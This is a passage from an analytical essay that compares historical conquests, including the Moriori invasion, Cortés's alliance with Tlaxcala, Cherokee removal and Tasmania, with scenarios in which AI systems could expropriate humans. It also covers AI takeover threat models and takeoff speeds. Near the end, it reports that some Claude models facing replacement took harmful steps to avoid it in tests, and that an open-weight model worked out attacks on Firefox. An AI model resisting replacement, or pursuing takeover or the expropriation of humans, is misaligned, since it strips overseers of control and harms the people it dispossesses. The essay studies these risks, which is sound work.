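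The invaders, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, came from north Taranaki. Waikato had driven them out of their homeland, and they were again under threat at Port Nicholson, now Wellington, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Manutukutuku* (2001). The Tribunal investigates Māori and Moriori claims that the government broke the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Britain and many Māori chiefs. Some members of the two tribes had sailed on whaling ships and brought back news of the islands. Rakataau, one of the conquerors, later told a court that his people met and agreed to go and take the land.

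Rakataau also said that before this they had taken land around Wellington and in Wairarapa. So they took more than they had lost in Taranaki, much as the German princes took more from the bishops than they had lost to France.

In late 1835, a British ship carried about 900 Māori to Rēkohu in two voyages. The Moriori welcomed and fed them. When the newcomers began to walk the land, some Moriori wanted to resist, but the elders Torea and Tapata persuaded them to keep Nunuku's law. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,600, outnumbered the invaders. The invaders attacked when the Moriori went back to their villages. They killed around 300 people, by Māori accounts, and enslaved the rest.

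| Date | Moriori population |
|---|---|
| Before European contact in 1791 | At least 2,000 |
| 1835, before the invasion | About 1,600 |
| After the killings | 1,200 to 1,300 |
| 1862 | 101 |
| 1901 | 31 (on Rēkohu) |

TheCollector's *A Detailed History of New Zealand's Colonial Period* quotes the 1862 figure from the historian P. M. Smith. By that figure, the population fell by about 1,500 in 27 years, and the killings of 1835–36 account for only a fifth of the fall. Many others died in slavery, from overwork, disease or what the Moriori called *kongenge*, a deep despair. According to accounts given to the Tribunal, the conquerors forbade them to marry and have children.

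Richards, in *Chatham Islands*, describes how Moriori slaves grew potatoes and other vegetables, which their captors sold to whalers and as far away as the Australian goldfields. Olson thought that hunter-gatherers rarely became slaves because they produced too little to be worth guarding. The Moriori had lived mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering, but they became worth keeping as captives once their captors could make them grow potatoes to sell to passing ships. Salib and Goldstein hope that AIs will trade with humans whose work they need, but the conquerors needed Moriori work and took it by force.

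### Losses passed down

The conquest closely fits the predatory answer. Waikato lost to Ngāpuhi, the Taranaki tribes lost to Waikato, and then some of the Taranaki tribes took everything from the Moriori. The timing also fits, since each group lost before it attacked the next. Old feuds may explain the fighting between mainland tribes, but the invaders had no known feud with the Moriori.

Without the tribes in the middle, the Moriori might have been safer for a time. Ngāpuhi had nearer targets and no obvious reason to sail to Rēkohu. But British settlers might have taken the islands instead, as they were then taking Tasmania.

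However, the range of capabilities had a large gap just above the Moriori. Even a tribe with few muskets was far more dangerous than a people who had given up killing and had no armed allies. The case therefore shows that intermediate agents can pass their losses on to the weakest, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if every gap were small.

The mainland tribes also had a way to catch up that humans in 2100 may lack. A tribe with flax or potatoes to sell could buy the same muskets as its enemies within a few years. It also needed a steady supply of powder, lead and repairs, but its members didn't need to become a different kind of being. Humans could perhaps use their property to buy augmentation or hire machines to defend them. If neither worked, they couldn't achieve the near-equality that helped to calm the mainland.

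### A court that recognised conquest

The invasion cannot test Hanson and Grace's expectation that one law for all would protect the weakest, because the Moriori and the mainland tribes had no common court or state before 1840. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 and brought both peoples under its law, but it took no action against the slavery until the late 1850s. The Tribunal found that the government could have intervened much earlier and that many Moriori died because it did not.

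In 1859 the conquerors began leasing land to European sheep and cattle farmers. They agreed to give the Moriori a share of the rent but never paid it. According to *Moriori* (Solomon 2019), Moriori elders led by Hirawanu Tapu petitioned Governor George Grey in 1862 for justice, freedom and the return of their land. A new magistrate improved some of their conditions the next year.

The Native Land Court, which decided who owned land under Māori custom, came to the islands in June 1870. Just under 100 Moriori lived there. There were about 20 Māori, because most of the conquerors had gone back to Taranaki, though some returned for the hearing. The main Māori claimant, Wi Naera Pomare, told the court, "By the power of my arm we took possession." The Moriori based their claim on their ancestors' long occupation and their own law of peace.

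*Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (Boast 2010) printed the judgments in full for the first time. Judge John Rogan, sitting with a Māori assessor, ruled that the Moriori had lost their land by conquest and that the conquerors had kept it by occupying it. The historian Michael King thought the Moriori had weakened their own case by describing their suffering, because this helped prove the conquest.

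The Moriori received 4,100 of about 175,000 acres in the main island's five blocks, or 2.3 percent, mostly as small reserves. They got nothing on Pitt Island, the second-largest. Ngāti Mutunga received almost everything else. Boast notes that the reserves at least gave the Moriori secure title, and that the chief judge reported both sides were pleased. Another historian, Bryan Gilling, finds it hard to believe that the Moriori were pleased.

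The decision is a well-known example of the "1840 rule", under which the court asked who had owned the land by Māori custom in 1840. A fixed date can act as a focal point, and after two decades of conquest and migration, it let the courts avoid reopening every old war. But it also favoured anyone who had seized land shortly before the date, as the invaders of Rēkohu had done only five years earlier. People who can see such a date coming have a reason to rob the weak first. In 2100, a rule that everyone keeps what they already own would protect humans only if the machines accepted it before taking humans' property.

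The same rule also hurt the conquerors. The government had confiscated large areas of Taranaki in the 1860s, and in 1866 another court dismissed claims to land there from people living on the Chathams because they had left it. Boast, who had earlier given evidence for Ngāti Mutunga, thinks these losses help to explain why the conquerors were so determined to keep Moriori land. If he is right, they twice passed their own losses on to the Moriori, first by invading the islands after Waikato drove them out, and then by insisting on their title after the government took their old home.

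Ngāti Tama did worse, ending up without recognised rights in either the Chathams or their Taranaki homeland. They made no claim on the Chathams in 1870, and in 1882 the court awarded the homeland to Ngāti Maniapoto on the grounds that Ngāti Tama had been defeated and had left.

### The settlement of 2020

Many Moriori left Rēkohu because they had almost no land. In its 2001 report, the Tribunal found that the Native Land Court had used the wrong criteria for the islands. It asked whether a decision based on custom should follow the Māori "right by arms" or the Moriori "right by peace". The Tribunal thought a panel of Māori would have reached a different result in 1870, but Boast doubts this.

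The government and the Moriori signed a settlement in February 2020, and Parliament put it into law in November 2021. The government apologized, paid 18 million New Zealand dollars plus interest, and returned eight sites covering about 1,300 hectares, or 1.3 percent of the islands. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles such settlements, says that it did not involve any private land, so private owners kept what they held.

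McClurg (2017), in *Special Factors (3) Relevant to Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Settlement Redress*, presents the case for Ngāti Mutunga, whose lead negotiator he was. He argues that the government's duty to protect land began in 1842 and was owed to whoever controlled the land then. He objects to the government's treating the two peoples as having equal status over the same islands. He considers King's 1989 history, which the Moriori had commissioned, one-sided and unfair to Ngāti Mutunga.

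Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga have intermarried, and McClurg says that every Moriori family that has always lived on the islands is also Ngāti Mutunga. The dispute continues anyway, because people can still choose which group to align with, and each group negotiates separately with the government. Grace hopes that mixed agents would make it harder to draw a line between humans and machines, but on the Chathams people still distinguish the two groups despite the intermarriage.

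The government is now negotiating a settlement with Ngāti Mutunga too. National Indigenous Times' *Tribe accuses New Zealand crown of bias over Indigenous land claims* reports that the Moriori negotiator, Māui Solomon, has accused the government of breaking a promise to stay neutral between the two groups. Solomon does not oppose a settlement for Ngāti Mutunga as such, but says the government already rewarded them in 1870 by giving them Moriori land.

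## Mexico, the Cherokee and Tasmania: the conquests both sides cite

The Moriori rarely come up in arguments about AI. Writers on AI risk more often cite European conquests of larger and better-known peoples, but they draw very different lessons from those conquests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, concludes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if its technology and diplomacy are only somewhat better than its enemies'. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and brought down an empire of several million people in little more than two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513,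 sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had been arguing against a simplistic model of takeover in which, roughly, a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. Cortés had a tiny fraction of the power in Mexico, but he could borrow the rest. Kokotajlo thinks an AI that is a little better than the others could do the same during a slow takeoff, in a world full of lesser AIs that humans mostly control.

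Some readers objected that the conquests were mostly due to smallpox. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He points out that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso took only ports, so the one example without an epidemic is also the smallest conquest.

Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. The British let some Indian princes keep their lands, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. He also told Filan a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing the people instead. Olson's stationary bandit also spares his subjects so that he can keep taxing them.

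Assadi and Kokotajlo don't strictly contradict each other, because Kokotajlo writes about who ends up in power and Assadi about who ends up with the property.

### Tlaxcala's choice

In 1519 the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, now Mexico City, led the alliance of three cities known as the Aztec empire. Tlaxcala, a confederation of small states to the east, had never submitted to them. The Mexica had surrounded it and cut off much of its trade, leaving it short of salt and cotton. Tlaxcala was an independent enemy of the empire, and it became Cortés's ally in the autumn of 1519. Kokotajlo wrongly describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling when Cortés took shelter there in 1520.

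The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, but after several hard battles their leaders decided that the strangers would be more useful as allies. They had a chance to reconsider in the summer of 1520, when the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, killed hundreds of his men and sent envoys to propose an alliance against the Spaniards. A young commander called Xicotencatl wanted to accept. The other leaders refused, and the following year Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged for desertion. The surviving accounts come from Spaniards and from Tlaxcalans seeking rewards, so the details are doubtful. But Tlaxcala's leaders evidently heard the case for stopping the Spaniards before it was too late, and chose instead to fight the Mexica, their old enemy.

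By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army. Some of the indigenous warriors came from Texcoco, one of the three cities that ruled the Aztec empire. Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts of his 13 boats over the mountains to the lake around the capital. Spanish steel, horses and ships mattered a great deal, and smallpox had already killed one Mexica ruler, but 1,000 men could not have besieged a city of 200,000 alone. The middle powers made the conquest possible, as the predatory answer predicts.

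### Privileges that wore away

They also profited from it for a while. The Spanish Crown gave many conquistadors an *encomienda*, the right to demand tribute and labour from the people of a district, but it kept Tlaxcala out of private hands. Tlaxcalans kept their own council, and their nobles could ride horses and carry swords. In 1591, when Spain needed settlers for its dangerous northern frontier, 400 Tlaxcalan families went there in return for land, noble status and freedom from tribute.

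At home, the Tlaxcalans believed Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute too, but from the 1530s they owed the Crown about 12,000 bushels of maize a year. They repeatedly sent envoys to Spain to defend their privileges. The historian Charles Gibson, in his study of the province, describes several fairly prosperous decades, then a decline late in the century as epidemics killed most of the people and Spanish farmers and ranchers moved onto the land. Huejotzingo, a smaller ally, did worse. In 1560 its council wrote to the king that the town had served Cortés even more faithfully than Tlaxcala had, and that a steep rise in tribute was ruining it.

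Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, because it is easier to run a country through people everyone already obeys. This is true of part of the family. Cortés tortured the last Mexica ruler, Cuauhtémoc, to find gold and hanged him in 1525. But he gave Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the tribute of the town of Tacuba, and in 1627 a descendant of her brother Pedro became a Spanish count. Lesser nobles usually ended up worse off. From the 1560s, royal officials taxed many of their dependants directly, and the population fell by perhaps 80 or 90 percent in a century, leaving few people to pay them.

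The Spaniards therefore took a great deal, but gradually and not everything. A B machine that helped C to rob the humans might do as well as Tlaxcala, which still exists as a Mexican state. But it would have to keep finding ways to be useful, and it would have nobody left to join if C broke its promises.

### The Cherokee under Georgia's law

The Cherokee of the southern Appalachians were also at first allies of the people who later dispossessed them. In 1814 they fought beside General Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creeks (Jenkins and Gray 2023, *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*). Between 1816 and 1820, Jackson signed five treaties in which the Creeks, Choctaws, Chickasaws and Cherokees gave up tens of millions of acres.

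The Cherokee did most of what Americans said they wanted Indians to do. They farmed with ploughs, ran mills and schools, and in 1827 adopted a constitution modelled on that of the United States. They published a newspaper in their own script, which Sequoyah had completed a few years earlier. They also kept slaves, and an 1835 census counted about 16,500 Cherokees in the East and about 1,600 enslaved Black people. The Cherokee constitution denied the vote to people of African descent, adopting a racial distinction that white Georgians used. This didn't protect the Cherokee, because white Georgians also drew a distinction between themselves and Indians.

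Georgia had been waiting for Cherokee land since 1802, when the federal government promised to end Indian titles in the state in return for Georgia's claims further west. Jenkins and Gray describe how southern members of Congress met in the winter of 1826–27 and decided to extend state law over the tribes. Georgia added the Cherokee lands to its counties in 1828, and the next year it voted to cancel all Cherokee law from June 1830. It also barred Indians from testifying against white people, so a Cherokee could do little in court if a settler stole his cattle. Prospectors came in large numbers after reports of gold in 1829.

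The Cherokee case is a serious problem for the hope that one law for all protects the weakest. The Cherokee had been safer under their own law, and Georgia dispossessed them by bringing them under its law, which gave them no vote and no voice in court. Hanson and Grace would reply that a law with such exceptions isn't the shared law they have in mind. But then humans in 2100 would need equal standing in the machines' legal system, not just a place in it, and some way of keeping that standing.

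### Three votes in the House

As president, Jackson asked Congress for land west of the Mississippi to exchange for the tribes' homelands. He said moving should be voluntary, but that anyone who stayed would have to live under state law. The Senate passed the Indian Removal Act in April 1830 by 28 votes to 19, and the House followed in May. The Atlantic gives the House vote as 102 to 97 and the Council on Foreign Relations as 101 to 97. On either count, three members could have defeated the bill by changing sides. According to The Atlantic, the bill would have failed without the constitutional clause that gave slave states extra seats by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved.

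Poor white settlers, the people just above the Cherokee, were among the keenest to take the land. They should have been the first to object if they feared being next. Most of the petitions against removal came from the North, where religious groups were active, and many were organised by women, who could not vote. These petitioners had no reason to fear for their own farms. Jenkins and Gray find that ideology predicted members' votes better than party or region did, and that members from anti-Jackson districts who supported removal lost votes at the next election. Opponents came within three votes of stopping the bill, and they seem to have acted mainly out of conscience, with very little fear of being next.

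In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. The Court, like the courts of the Holy Roman Empire, had no troops. Georgia ignored the ruling, Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the state distributed Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away the rest without their government's authority, and the Senate approved the treaty with barely the two-thirds majority it needed. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees and held them in camps in 1838. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 people, or one in four, died in the camps, on the journey west or soon after it. The demographer Russell Thornton has argued for about twice that number.

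### Was removal irrational?

Assadi thinks removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Thomas Jefferson had planned to encourage Indians to take up modern farming, which would leave them with land to spare, and then to press them to sell it. Assadi calls this plan economically rational but unjust. He argues that Jackson gave other tribes good reason to stop negotiating when he broke the government's promises, and that this made the later Indian wars worse.

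The contrast between the two presidents is overstated. Jenkins and Gray note that Jefferson drafted a constitutional amendment to let Congress exchange western land for Indian homelands, and pressed the Cherokee in particular to leave. Farming had also made the Cherokee less willing to sell, because they now had fields, houses and mills to lose.

The cost of removal is better evidence for Assadi. *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a book review, reports that the government budgeted $500,000 and spent about $75 million. At $1.25 an acre, the minimum price of federal land, the government would have had to sell 60 million acres to recover that. By a common estimate, treaties in Jackson's time gave the government about 100 million acres east of the Mississippi, so it is unclear whether it lost money.

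But the people who pushed for removal didn't have to pay for most of it. Saunt, in *Unworthy Republic*, the book under review, blames southern slave owners and the Wall Street financiers who funded the policy. A planter who gained $10,000 worth of cotton land and paid $10 more in tax would profit greatly even if the country as a whole lost. A few C machines could likewise profit from a robbery that left the whole economy worse off.

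Removal also did little to make other people's property less secure. Murtazashvili's *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* describes a country where settlers had secure titles while Indians faced a predatory state. The Congress that passed the Removal Act also passed a law giving squatters on federal land the first right to buy it. Settlers who received Cherokee farms evidently didn't expect Georgia to take them back for someone else. This is probably the best historical evidence against Assadi's claim that robbing one group frightens all owners, and it fits Grace's warning that robbing one group sets little precedent for robbing others when the line between them is clear enough.

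### When settlers fought and when they bargained

If removal destroyed trust, as Assadi says, there should have been fewer treaties and more battles afterwards. The model in *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) helps to test this. Settlers and Indians could fight over land or bargain over it. Fighting wastes lives and property, so some deal would usually leave both sides better off than a war.

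Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to each side, and a war would cost the settlers 15 and the tribe 10. If both sides think the settlers have an 80 percent chance of winning, the settlers expect 65 from a war (80 minus 15) and the tribe expects 10 (20 minus 10). Any deal that gives the settlers between 65 and 90 percent of the land is better for both. They fight only if they disagree enough about who would win:

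(p + q − 1) × V > c + d

Here p and q are the settlers' and the tribe's estimates of their own chances of winning, V is the value of the land, and c and d are what a war would cost the settlers and the tribe. If the tribe puts its chance at 40 percent while the settlers still put theirs at 80 percent, the left side is 20 and the right side is 25, so they make a deal. But if the federal army does the fighting and the settlers' cost falls to 5, the right side drops to 15 and they go to war.

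Something like this may have happened. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that in the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. Anderson and McChesney blame the standing army that dates from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers mostly had to fight for themselves or rely on local militias. The American Conservative adds that bargaining is easier where other tribes recognise a tribe's rights to its land. Such rights were often less clear on the Plains. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the turn to about 1830, the year of the Removal Act, which would fit Assadi's explanation. So much changed in the same twenty years that it is hard to tell how much of the fighting was due to lost trust.

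The army may not deserve so much of the blame either. In *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) collected records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflicts, and the killing stopped once state institutions arrived. Fewer people died where the tribe was well organised and militarily strong, as the bargaining model predicts.

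Indians lost land even in peacetime. In the example, the tribe loses at least 65 percent of its land without fighting. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, calls the American method "efficient expropriation". Even the winners lost lives and money in war. King Philip's War of 1675–76 killed one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's men, and George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it. So officials preferred to buy, but they used bluffs, fraud and threats to lower the price. Georgia's governor said in 1830 that treaties were "expedients" for getting land from "savage people" without bloodshed.

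Kades thinks the most important trick was a rule that only the government could buy Indian land, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Americans could no longer bid against each other, so the price stayed low. Machines could do the same to humans by agreeing that only one of them may buy land from a human. The sales would not look like theft, and machines that own land would have no reason to fear for their own property.

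### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia around 12,000 years ago, and over time its people stopped making some tools and catching fish. Assadi's comparison of them to humans of half a million years ago is misleading, because they were modern humans with a simple set of tools. Archaeologists disagree about whether they had lost skills or adapted to the island.

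Estimates of Tasmania's Aboriginal population when the British arrived in 1803 range from about 3,000 to 10,000. By 1830 there were about 24,000 colonists, and about a million sheep grazed on Aboriginal hunting grounds. In the Black War, which lasted from the mid-1820s to 1832, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, though this second figure is uncertain because many killers kept quiet. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long cordon, the Black Line, which captured two people.

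More than 700 of those men were convicts. Britain had shipped them to the island and made them work for free settlers, often as shepherds on remote land, where they did much of the killing and suffered many of the deaths. So even Tasmania, which had the widest gap of the three cases, had people in the middle, and they had lost their own freedom to the strong. Many were frightened and others followed their masters' orders, so it would be too simple to say they killed to make up for that loss.

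On paper, the same law applied to colonists and Aboriginal people. Arthur's government put up painted boards showing a colonist hanged for murdering an Aboriginal man, and an Aboriginal man hanged for murdering a colonist. In practice, the colony hanged four Aboriginal men and never tried a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person.

Assadi also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Yet the war ended through negotiation. From 1830 George Augustus Robinson, a builder working for Governor Arthur, travelled the island with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made an agreement, which the British then broke. In 1846 some of them wrote in a petition to Queen Victoria that they had not been captives, but had given up their country freely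 under an agreement with Arthur.

The colony sent around 200 people to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. In the interview, Assadi tentatively called it Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic. By 1847 only 47 people remained on Flinders Island. He writes that the reasons for the deaths are still not fully understood, but historians generally point to influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis, made worse by poor food and damp, crowded housing.

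He also told Filan that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct". Australians long believed this, and said the last was Truganini, one of Robinson's companions, who died in 1876. But Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island, lived until 1905, recorded songs in her language and had eleven children. Many other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. Assadi mentions the sealers' descendants, but says genetic evidence does not support many other people's claims to be Aboriginal. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Aboriginal organisations have argued over who counts as Aboriginal, but an Aboriginal community clearly survives.

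### Why the Spaniards took less

| | Mexico | The Cherokee | Tasmania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides | Moderate | Small in farming and law, large in numbers | Very large |
| People in the middle | Tlaxcala and other city-states | Poor white settlers | Convicts and sealers |
| Common law | None before the conquest | Treaties and a Supreme Court ruling that nobody enforced | On paper only |
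| What the conquerors wanted | Tribute, labour and silver | Land | Land |
| What the weaker side kept at first | Local government and much of its farmland | Poorer land in the West | Almost nothing |

Assadi expects conquerors to take more when the capability gap is wider. Mexico and Tasmania fit this well, but the Cherokee case does not. The Cherokee were closer to their conquerors in farming, law and government than the Mexica had been to the Spaniards, and they had better legal protection than the Mexica or the Tasmanians, yet they lost nearly all of their homeland.

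The conquerors' aims explain the pattern better. The Spaniards needed people to pay tribute and dig silver, so they had a reason to leave villages in place. Georgia's planters and Tasmania's graziers wanted the land empty. Kades similarly suggests that the French got on better with Indians than the British did because the French came for furs and depended on Indian trappers, while the British came to farm. Humans who live on rent in 2100 would be much closer to the Cherokee than to the villagers of Mexico.

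## The range of AI capability today and whether it will last

The research group Epoch AI tries to measure the gaps between AI systems by combining scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 5 points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress.

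That lead lasted about a week. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's next model roughly tied with Anthropic's at the top of the index. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent ranges for the best models of mid-2026 extend about 3 points either way, which is between two and three months of progress. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, 3 points below its later score. So a four-month lead is not much larger than the measurement error.

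### Fifty-eight models in seven months

Epoch's data include 58 models that 13 developers released between late January and mid-August 2026. Their scores range from 142 to 162. The largest gap between adjacent scores is 2.2 points, or about two months of progress, and all the other gaps are about 1 point or less. At least among machines, then, there is a smooth capability gradient.

Developers create much of this range on purpose, because customers don't always want to pay for the best. On a single day in July, OpenAI released three models that score 161, 159 and 156. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that for most purposes Fable is not much better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to TrustList's *Claude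 Fable 5.2*, a product listing, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, and Fable for ambitious projects in which it can delegate to smaller models. Assadi's prediction that simple work will keep small AIs in business has held so far.

The top of the range is much less varied than the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic trained the eight highest-scoring of the 58 models, but Grace's argument depends on there being many independent agents near the top.

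### Models anyone can run and models nobody outside can see

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so converting points into months gives only a rough estimate.

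The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and computer security. One open-weight model, GLM-5.3, worked out how to attack six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that users had not yet received, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A model half a year behind can evidently still do damage, which matters if weaker agents are to deter robbery by inflicting losses on the robber.

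Gaps between countries are similar in size. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The top of the range is harder to see, because laboratories use new models internally before they sell them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside and saw performance data on unreleased models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the best private model were three months ahead of the best public one, it would score 3 or 4 points higher at the usual pace, but outsiders cannot rule out a larger gap.

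Equally capable agents can differ in what they are able to do to others. According to TrustList, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit what it will do in biology and computer security, and Anthropic reserves Mythos for approved organisations.

### Where humans stand

Humans have no single place in this range. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Assadi points out that AIs, like people, tend to be good at many things if they are good at one, but that their pattern of abilities differs from that of humans. No human can solve mathematics olympiad problems and write convincingly about the Ming-Qing transition but can't change a light bulb.

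Hong tested six models, including the two leading ones, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The best models are still worse than a competent colleague at some skills, even though they far surpass most people at others.

This unevenness gives humans some protection while it lasts. Agents who each do something better than the rest have a reason to trade, and would disagree about who counts as "the weak". Assadi expects humans and AIs to work together for a long period because of it, during which AIs will get used to human property law. But agents can still tell a person from a machine, even when skills are uneven.

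### Are today's models agents at all?

None of the 58 models owns anything, so none has property that could be expropriated. Assadi wants to give property only to AIs with goals that persist across situations. In the interview, Filan said that Claude was then not very good at tasks that required staying coherent for a couple of hours. Models have improved a great deal since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure. However, a model could work well for a week on somebody else's project and still have no goals of its own when the project ended.

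Models from one developer also share much of their training and may act alike. In 2025, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Like exact copies, such models might find it easier to organise a plot, or they might all refuse to join one.

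Intermediate agents can protect others only while they remain available, and commercial models don't remain available for long. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. It removed the model again in February 2026, less than two years after its release. TrustList reports that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which guarantees it one year of availability.

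In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. The company made these promises partly for safety, because in some test scenarios Claude models that faced replacement had taken harmful steps to avoid it. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog.

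A model whose weights are in storage still exists, but it cannot object to a robbery, withdraw its labour or join an alliance. Its position is roughly that of the German monks after 1803, who survived the loss of their monasteries but no longer had any say in what happened to them. Open-weight models are harder to remove because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best AI from a year or less earlier. Less capable models are therefore unlikely to disappear, although the specific models will change each year.

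A smooth range of capabilities protects the weakest agents only if stronger agents hold back for fear of being expropriated next. That fear restrains an agent only if it expects to be around when its turn comes, and most of today's AI systems will not be.

### From Hanson and Yudkowsky to Kokotajlo

Whether the range lasts depends partly on how AI takeoff happens, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or less, inside a single project. That would leave almost no agents of intermediate capability. Hanson thought that progress would come from many separate improvements, which projects would sell to and copy from each other, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. In that case there would be many intermediate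 agents.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sided mostly with Hanson in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have changed the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year.

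Christiano's definition concerns progress over time and does not directly cover how far apart agents are at any one moment. Kokotajlo used this in 2019 to argue that a slow takeoff can still give one project a decisive lead. Being ahead in technology wins conflicts, and the faster technology advances, the shorter the lead a project needs. If a country with a thirty-year technological lead can defeat its rivals, and AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, then a three-year lead is enough.

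A rival that always stays six months behind the leader shows how much this matters:

| Time in which capability doubles | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

In the first row, the rival is nearly equal to the leader. In the last row, the gap between the two is larger than the 58-fold gap between the weakest and strongest in the earlier population of eleven grades. The leader's progress is smooth in both rows.

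The leader could fill the gap by keeping its older versions running. If it released a new model every month, five of its earlier models would fall between it and the rival in capability, each half as capable as the next. But the leader would own these models and the chips they run on, so they would be about as likely to defend humans against it as a B machine that rents its chips from C.

The table also assumes that the lag stays at six months, but it may shrink as research speeds up. If capability goes from doubling every year to doubling every month, research is going twelve times as fast. A rival whose research speeds up just as much needs only 15 days to do what used to take six months, so the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable. A gradient can therefore last through a very fast takeoff if those behind speed up along with those in front. Rivals might keep up by using open-weight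 models in their own research, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its secrets. They will find it harder if the leader keeps its best AI researchers, human and artificial, to itself.

### When research feeds on itself

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have studied how fast progress could become once AIs do the research, if the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. Their answer depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

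Two effects compete. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. But the total effort so far is twice as large after each doubling, so the next doubling takes twice as much work. If efficiency has doubled r times, research is 2^r times as fast, and the time needed for the next doubling of effort is:

next time = last time × 2 ÷ 2^r

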